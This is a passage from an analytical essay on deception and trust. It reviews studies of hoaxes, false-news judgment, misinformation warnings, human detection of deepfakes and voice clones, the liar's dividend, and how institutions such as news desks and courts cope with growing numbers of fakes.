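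Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that people are not generally gullible but argues that Mercier underestimates deception, using two of his own stories as evidence. As a student, Mercier gave €20 to a man who claimed to be a doctor who had lost his wallet and needed a taxi. Around 1850, Samuel Thompson, the first person to be called a "con man", approached strangers in New York and Philadelphia as if he knew them and asked whether they trusted him with their watches. Some handed them over and never saw them again.

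Mercier explains that the victims may not have fully trusted these men, but found it awkward to accuse a respectable person of fraud. The critic replies that this makes deception easier, because every society has people who will exploit good manners. Here too, doubting someone has social consequences, though much milder ones than in a support group. The critic also suggests that vigilance may have led to more elaborate deceptions. In the anthropologist Manvir Singh's account of shamanism, for example, shamans compete to convince people of their powers, so their performances become more dramatic.

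The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Persuading one person in 10,000 is a failure for a politician but may make a scammer rich. The absurd email in the example above made a profit even though it worked on only 40 people out of a million. Mercier can therefore be right that most people resist most messages, and the critic can also be right that deception is often profitable.

Mercier's distinction between beliefs also does little to explain fraud. Madoff's clients acted on their beliefs when they gave him their savings, and so do members of support groups who spend evenings comforting people who are not ill. The distinction is more useful for conspiracy theories and false news, which people can repeat without risking anything. Even there, researchers need to measure what people do. If they call a belief reflective only because nobody seems to have acted on it, they can't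 then use that label to explain why nobody did.

### The fakes nobody has found

Researchers can study only the fakes that somebody has exposed, and these may differ from the rest. Wikipedia's editors eventually caught all 21,218 of the hoaxes in Kumar and colleagues' study. When the researchers ran their program on the rest of the encyclopedia, it found a hoax article about Steve Moertel, supposedly a popcorn entrepreneur born in Cairo, which had survived for 6 years and 11 months. Another, about an invented children's author, Maurice Foxell, had lasted 1 year and 7 months.

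Undiscovered hoaxes would change some of the study's findings much more than others. If another 2,000 hoaxes had been on Wikipedia undiscovered for over a year, the share that volunteers caught within an hour of patrol would fall only from 90% to 82%, but the share that lasted more than a year would rise from about 1% to nearly 10%. The study is therefore good evidence that volunteers catch most hoaxes quickly, but it could greatly underestimate how many last.

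The other cases have the same problem. A Ponzi scheme needs ever more new money, so it will probably collapse even if regulators never notice it, but a fund manager who exaggerates profits slightly each year may retire without anyone finding out. Feldman's patients came to light because somebody in the group became suspicious, and a person who invents one ordinary illness and then recovers may never arouse suspicion. The academic hoaxers whom Levy discusses intended to reveal their own fakes.

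Known fakes are the ones that were caught, so they may be more dramatic than undiscovered ones, and the people behind them may have been greedier or more careless. A list of warning signs based on known fakes will work best against the kind that people already catch. This bias also makes it harder to test whether fakes succeed most often where checking is hard, because researchers are least likely to find them there.

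Researchers can partly avoid the problem by comparing exposed fakes that lasted with those that failed at once, as Kumar and colleagues did. They learn more when they know the truth in advance, as Levine's team did in the cheating game. To test the whole prediction, they could plant harmless false claims in different settings, varying one condition at a time, and count how many people believed each one. This would be easy to do with claims about a shop's opening hours but much harder to justify in a support group for people with cancer, where the harm done by doubting people matters most.

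## What happens when people expect more fakes

When people judge news headlines, they lean slightly towards doubt, though they usually lean towards believing a speaker. In *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, Pfänder and Altay pooled 67 articles in which 194,438 participants from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true and false headlines. Fact-checkers had debunked nearly all of the false ones.

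Participants told true news from false news well, rating true news 1.12 standard deviations higher on average (Cohen's *d*). They were also better at recognizing false news than true news, by 0.32 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (accurate), true headlines averaged 0.60 and false ones 0.36, before weighting by study size, so true headlines were rated 0.40 too low and false ones 0.36 too high.

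The lean towards doubt is small, and many people don't share it. In the studies that published individual answers, about 80% of participants rated true news as more accurate than false news, but only 59% leaned towards doubt, and 35% towards belief.

### Why people judge news differently from conversation

Readers have much better clues to false news than listeners get from a liar's face and voice. The outlets that people trust least publish more false news, according to Pfänder and Altay, and false stories tend to be more surprising, sensational and politically slanted than true ones.

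The lean towards doubt probably has several causes. Many people have little trust in journalists, and they trust news less when they see it on social media, which is how many of these experiments present headlines. The lean was 0.23 for plain headlines but 0.56 for headlines with a picture and an opening sentence, as in a Facebook post. The experiments also ask participants to judge accuracy, so they no longer presume honesty. That can't fully explain the lean, because experiments on lying do the same and still find a truth bias.

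Fact-checkers tend to investigate stories that somebody already finds suspicious, so the false headlines in these experiments may be unusually easy to doubt. Three of the papers avoided this problem by using headlines collected as news outlets published them, which participants and fact-checkers rated soon afterwards. Their 10,170 American participants were worse than average at telling true news from false, and leaned towards believing the headlines.

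The lean also depended on politics. Participants clearly leaned towards doubt when a story went against their political side (0.58), but not when it favoured their side (−0.20, which could be due to chance). They told true stories from false ones about equally well in both cases.

These differences are easier to explain if people adjust their belief to what they expect of a source, as Street argues. But because the experiments have participants judge accuracy, they can't show whether people presume that news is true when they scroll through it in everyday life.

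### What it costs to doubt reliable news

If most news is reliable, doubting it can do more damage than believing the occasional false story. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022) used a simple model to estimate this trade-off in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*. They assumed that 5% of the news people read is misinformation, which they define as news from sources that regularly publish false, misleading or highly partisan stories. They also assumed that people believe 60% of reliable news and 30% of misinformation, roughly as in experiments. The model's score is the number of reliable items believed minus the number of misinformation items believed.

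| For every 1,000 news items | Reliable items believed | Misinformation items believed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At present | 570 | 15 | 555 |
| Nobody believes any misinformation | 570 | 0 | 570 |
| Belief in reliable news rises from 60% to 62% | 589 | 15 | 574 |

Slightly increasing people's belief in reliable news therefore does more good than stopping all belief in misinformation. Acerbi and colleagues used simulations to put the break-even point at an increase of one percentage point. The arithmetic gives about 1.6 points (15/950), and one point is enough only if misinformation makes up less than about 3% of the news. Their conclusion still holds, because 1.6 points is also a small increase.

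A bigger weakness is that the score counts every item equally. If believing a piece of misinformation did ten times as much harm as missing a reliable story, belief in reliable news would have to rise by almost 16 points to do as much good as eliminating belief in misinformation. Acerbi and colleagues reply that a reliable story can correct any dangerous falsehood, so the benefit of believing the correction equals the harm of believing the falsehood. But most reliable stories don't correct anything dangerous, so the average benefit may still be much smaller. The 5% figure also comes from research in the United States and Europe that leaves out private chats and people's own posts.

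Reliable news items outnumber misinformation by 19 to 1 in this model, so a warning that lowers belief in misinformation by 19 points does no good overall if it also lowers belief in reliable news by one point.

### Warnings that also lower belief in the truth

In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested whether common warnings have this side effect. The study had 6,127 participants in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Except for a control group, each participant saw two posts on an imitation Facebook page with fact-checks, tips for judging the news, or news reports about misinformation. The researchers wrote two versions of each kind of post. Participants then rated several true and false claims.

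In the United States, five of the six versions lowered belief in false claims, but four of the six lowered belief in true ones. One fact-check, which emphasized who had made a false claim, lowered the average rating of false claims by 0.35 points and of true claims by 0.11. A news report that discussed misinformation without mentioning its rarity lowered the two ratings by 0.14 and 0.13. The fact-check helped people tell true claims from false ones, while the news report mostly made them more doubtful of both.

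In the United States, only the fact-checks made people better at telling true information from false. Nothing did in Poland, where the news report without context made people worse at it. The effects in Hong Kong were in similar directions but could have been due to chance.

The American fact-check lowered belief in false claims only about three times as much as belief in true ones, so even it would fail the 19-to-1 test if it affected everything people read in the same way. But participants rated just a few claims, right after seeing the posts. When the researchers surveyed the Americans again a week later, all the effects had disappeared. One warning is therefore unlikely to do lasting harm or good. People who see warnings every day might react differently, but the experiment didn't test that.

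Warnings can also make people doubt particular sources. In *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust*, Thorson (2024) found that most news reports about misinformation blame social media, and that reading them lowered trust in news on social media but raised trust in print news. If newspapers are more accurate than social media feeds, this shift in trust is more useful than doubting everything.

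### Feeds with more false news

Instead of warning people that false news is common, researchers can show them more of it. In *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust*, Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024) gave 2,735 Americans sets of headlines of which 17%, 33%, 50%, 66% or 83% were false. Those who saw a higher share of false headlines came away with less trust in the news. Their accuracy ratings for individual headlines were no different from other participants', and they were no better or worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but they became more overconfident in their ability to do so.

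In this experiment, more false news therefore changed only people's opinion of the news and of themselves, not discrimination or bias. A 2023 draft by Altay and colleagues reported that participants also became more doubtful of the headlines, but the published version doesn't repeat this.

*Adaptive Intuitions Shape Susceptibility to Misinformation* reports two experiments with a different result. Participants saw feeds of mostly true or mostly false headlines, and they made more mistakes, and faster ones, about whichever kind was rare. People with mostly true feeds tended to believe the few false headlines, and those with mostly false feeds tended to doubt the few true ones. The researchers consider this a sensible adaptation, since leaning towards the common answer reduces mistakes overall. It is a change in bias, much like the one in Street's experiment when people heard that most players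 had lied.

The two sets of experiments gave conflicting results on whether a short session can change how people judge headlines. If it can, how long the change lasts matters most. *Adaptive Intuitions* found that people's first reactions lagged somewhat behind a change in the mix of true and false headlines, so someone who spends an evening reading a feed full of made-up stories might doubt an accurate newspaper the next morning.

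### How well people detect synthetic media

AI can now produce realistic text, images, voices and videos, which researchers call synthetic media. A deepfake is a synthetic image or recording that appears to show a real person or event. Synthetic media can be used honestly, as when someone who has lost the ability to speak uses a copy of their own voice. A genuine photograph can also mislead people if its caption is false. The following experiments test whether people can tell how something was made, which is a different skill from telling whether its message is honest.

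AI-generated still images can be hard to tell from real photographs. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) asked 165 people to classify real photographs and carefully chosen AI images. They were right 54% of the time, the same as the average accuracy for judging lies. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of synthetic faces and finds that untrained people were often close to chance with high-quality ones.

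Text is also hard to judge. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which reviewers mistook 32% of scientific abstracts written by ChatGPT for genuine ones. The experiment used an early version of ChatGPT, so reviewers would probably miss more abstracts by current models. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) describes a large 2024 study in several countries in which people often did no better than chance at telling AI-generated images, audio or text from human-made ones, and tended to think the AI versions were human-made.

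How well people detect fake voices depends heavily on the technology. For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service and asked 300 listeners whether each recording was real. The listeners correctly identified 67% of the real voices as real and 61% of the clones as fake. Other listeners heard pairs of recordings without being told that any were synthetic. They thought a clone and the voice it copied were the same person about 80% of the time.

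Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* that generic AI voices, which don't copy anyone in particular, were fairly easy to tell from real ones, but voice clones were almost impossible to distinguish.

*Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people generally do better with video, although accuracy in earlier studies ranges from 58% to 89%. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), the 195 participants judged about 76% of the videos correctly. They were more accurate on real videos than on deepfakes, but equally confident about both. In *Synthetic Realities* (2025), Sarfraz, Karim and Kim showed 87 people silent clips of films, historical scenes and landscapes. Viewers spotted 79% of the clips AI had made by animating a still image, but only 43% of those it had made from a written description.

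| | Real items judged real | Fakes judged real | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake videos (*Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*) | 79% | 28% | 51 |
| Generic AI voices (Lavan and colleagues) | 81% | 41% | 40 |
| Voice clones (Barrington and colleagues) | 67% | 39% | 28 |
| Silent AI clips (Sarfraz and colleagues) | 64% | 43% | 21 |
| Voice clones (Lavan and colleagues) | 62% | 58% | 4 |

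The difference in the last column roughly measures discrimination. The same difference averaged 8 points for lies, so most of these fakes were easier to spot than lies, but the better clones were harder. AI has improved since researchers made these fakes, so people would probably do worse with the newest ones.

Viewers in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues called 36% of the real clips and 57% of the AI clips synthetic, which is less than half overall. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that viewers tended to assume videos were synthetic. Viewers were suspicious of landscapes, though, and took about half of the real landscape clips for AI.

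In a smaller experiment, *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) had people and AI voices read the same phone scam scripts, with the same "ums" and pauses. The 22 listeners correctly told human from AI only 37.5% of the time. There were only two human speakers and two AI voices, so one human with a flat delivery could account for much of this, and the result isn't good evidence that people generally do worse than chance. But the experiment does show that a scammer can write an "um" into an AI voice's script, so hearing one is weak evidence that a caller is human.

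### Better fakes make real recordings less believable

Lavan and colleagues also found that the quality of the fakes affected how often listeners believed real voices were human. They used the same 40 human recordings in two experiments with 50 listeners each. Listeners who heard the recordings mixed with generic AI voices judged 81% of them human. Those who heard them mixed with clones judged only 62% human, although they hadn't been given a stronger warning.

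The totals suggest that listeners were no more suspicious in the second experiment than in the first. They called about 61% of all the voices human in the first and 60% in the second. But they were much worse at telling which voices were real in the second, so they accepted some clones in place of real voices. In a third experiment, with all three kinds of voice together, listeners again called about 60% of the voices human, including 72% of the real ones and 70% of the clones.

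Genuine recordings can lose credibility even if people don't become more cynical, just as a wasp's stripes protect it less when hoverflies have them too. The comparison used different groups of listeners, and at least half of the voices they heard were synthetic. Someone who gets one cloned voicemail a year would have less reason to doubt their other voicemails.

Warning people about deepfakes can make them distrust real videos and does not, by itself, help them recognize fakes. Altay and Acerbi (2023) cite a 2022 study by Ternovski and colleagues in which alarming accounts of deepfakes made people more doubtful of both real and fake videos. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026) concludes that realistic AI videos also reduce confidence in authentic ones.

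### The liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit people get by dismissing real evidence as fake. The better known deepfakes become, the easier it is for a politician to deny a genuine recording.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats the liar's dividend as a problem of inference, in which a denial becomes more credible as people come to think fabrication is more common. Suppose a voter can't tell real recordings from fake ones and thinks that 2% of damaging recordings are fake. Every falsely accused politician denies the recording, and so do half of the guilty ones. Among 1,000 recordings, the voter would expect 20 true denials and 490 false ones, so a denial would seem to have about a 4% chance of being true. If the voter comes to think that 20% are fake, that chance rises to 33%, even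 if the actual number of fakes hasn't changed.

The dividend shrinks if all the guilty politicians learn to use it. Once everyone denies everything, a denial carries no information, and the voter returns to their initial estimate of 2% or 20%. The guilty would still benefit if voters overestimated how common fakes are.

Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* summarizes experiments in which participants learned of a real political scandal and then read the politician's response. Some politicians claimed that the story was misinformation or a deepfake, while others apologized, issued a simple denial or didn't respond. Claims of misinformation made participants more willing to support the politician. According to a blog post, *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), these claims worked against written reports but not against clear video evidence.

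A newer experiment suggests that video may no longer offer that protection. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed people a video of a politician in one of two potentially scandalous incidents, followed by either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Politicians who made the false claim got higher ratings for leadership and credibility, and more people thought the video had been manipulated, according to Holistic News' *Even a Real Recording Can Be Called a Deepfake. Infocalypse Is Coming*.

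However, an apology confirms that the video is real, so the politicians who called the video a deepfake may have done better only because the others had confessed. To isolate the liar's dividend, researchers would need to compare the deepfake claim with an ordinary denial, such as "I never said that".

People can also reject genuine evidence because they dislike what it shows. During the war in Sudan, supporters of the army spread a rumour that Hmedti, the leader of the rival Rapid Support Forces, was dead, and dismissed all later footage of him as fake. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) cites a survey of 378 people who had seen a video of him after his supposed death. About 53% believed it was real, and the rest distrusted it or were unsure.

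The possibility of AI fakes probably explains only part of that doubt. Well-known politicians had confirmed Hmedti's death, and other rumours said the man in the videos was a twin or a double. A third of the people surveyed had been happy to hear that Hmedti was dead. The survey can't show how many people would have doubted the video before deepfakes existed.

### When an institution stops presuming good faith

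Courts can't ignore a claim that evidence is fake. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) considers how such claims could affect the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes. A commander shown a video of himself giving an unlawful order could say that someone had cloned his voice. The claim can help him even if the judges don't believe it, for instance if the prosecution has to spend months proving that the video is genuine.

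One response is to ask for proof of origin, such as a digital signature that a camera adds to a recording so anyone can check whether it has been altered. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that this would protect signed recordings but make unsigned ones easier to deny, because people would wonder why they weren't signed. For example, if a villager filmed an attack on an old phone that couldn't sign recordings, the footage could be easier to deny than it was before.

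The Dutch tax office stopped assuming good faith when it cut off payments to whole groups of parents before investigating them. This let it act quickly on suspected fraud, but it could no longer tell fraudsters from parents who had forgotten a signature.

An institution that investigates properly can still lose a lot of genuine material when fakes multiply. A news desk, for example, might have time to check 500 videos from the public each month and publish only those that prove genuine. If it receives 1,000 genuine videos and 20 fakes in an ordinary month and picks which to check at random, it publishes about 490 genuine ones. If the number of fakes rises to 1,000, it publishes only about 250. It still publishes no fakes, but it now spends half its time checking them, so about 240 fewer honest people get their videos published.

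The desk could publish more genuine videos by first checking those from people it knows. Suppose that its regular contributors send 300 of the genuine videos and none of the fakes. After checking those, it has time to check 200 videos from strangers, and about 82 of them will be genuine. It now publishes 382 videos instead of 250, but an honest stranger's chance of publication falls from 25% to 12%. That is a serious loss if the people who film an attack or a flood are usually strangers to the desk.

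Levy's condition for ending default trust is that fraud has become so common that trust does more harm than good. The desk's public inbox could therefore meet that condition long before its regular contributors do. The desk also needs to keep checking some strangers' videos at random. Otherwise it would never find out if the fakes had stopped, and would keep turning honest people away, like the lenders who lost their money once and never lent again.
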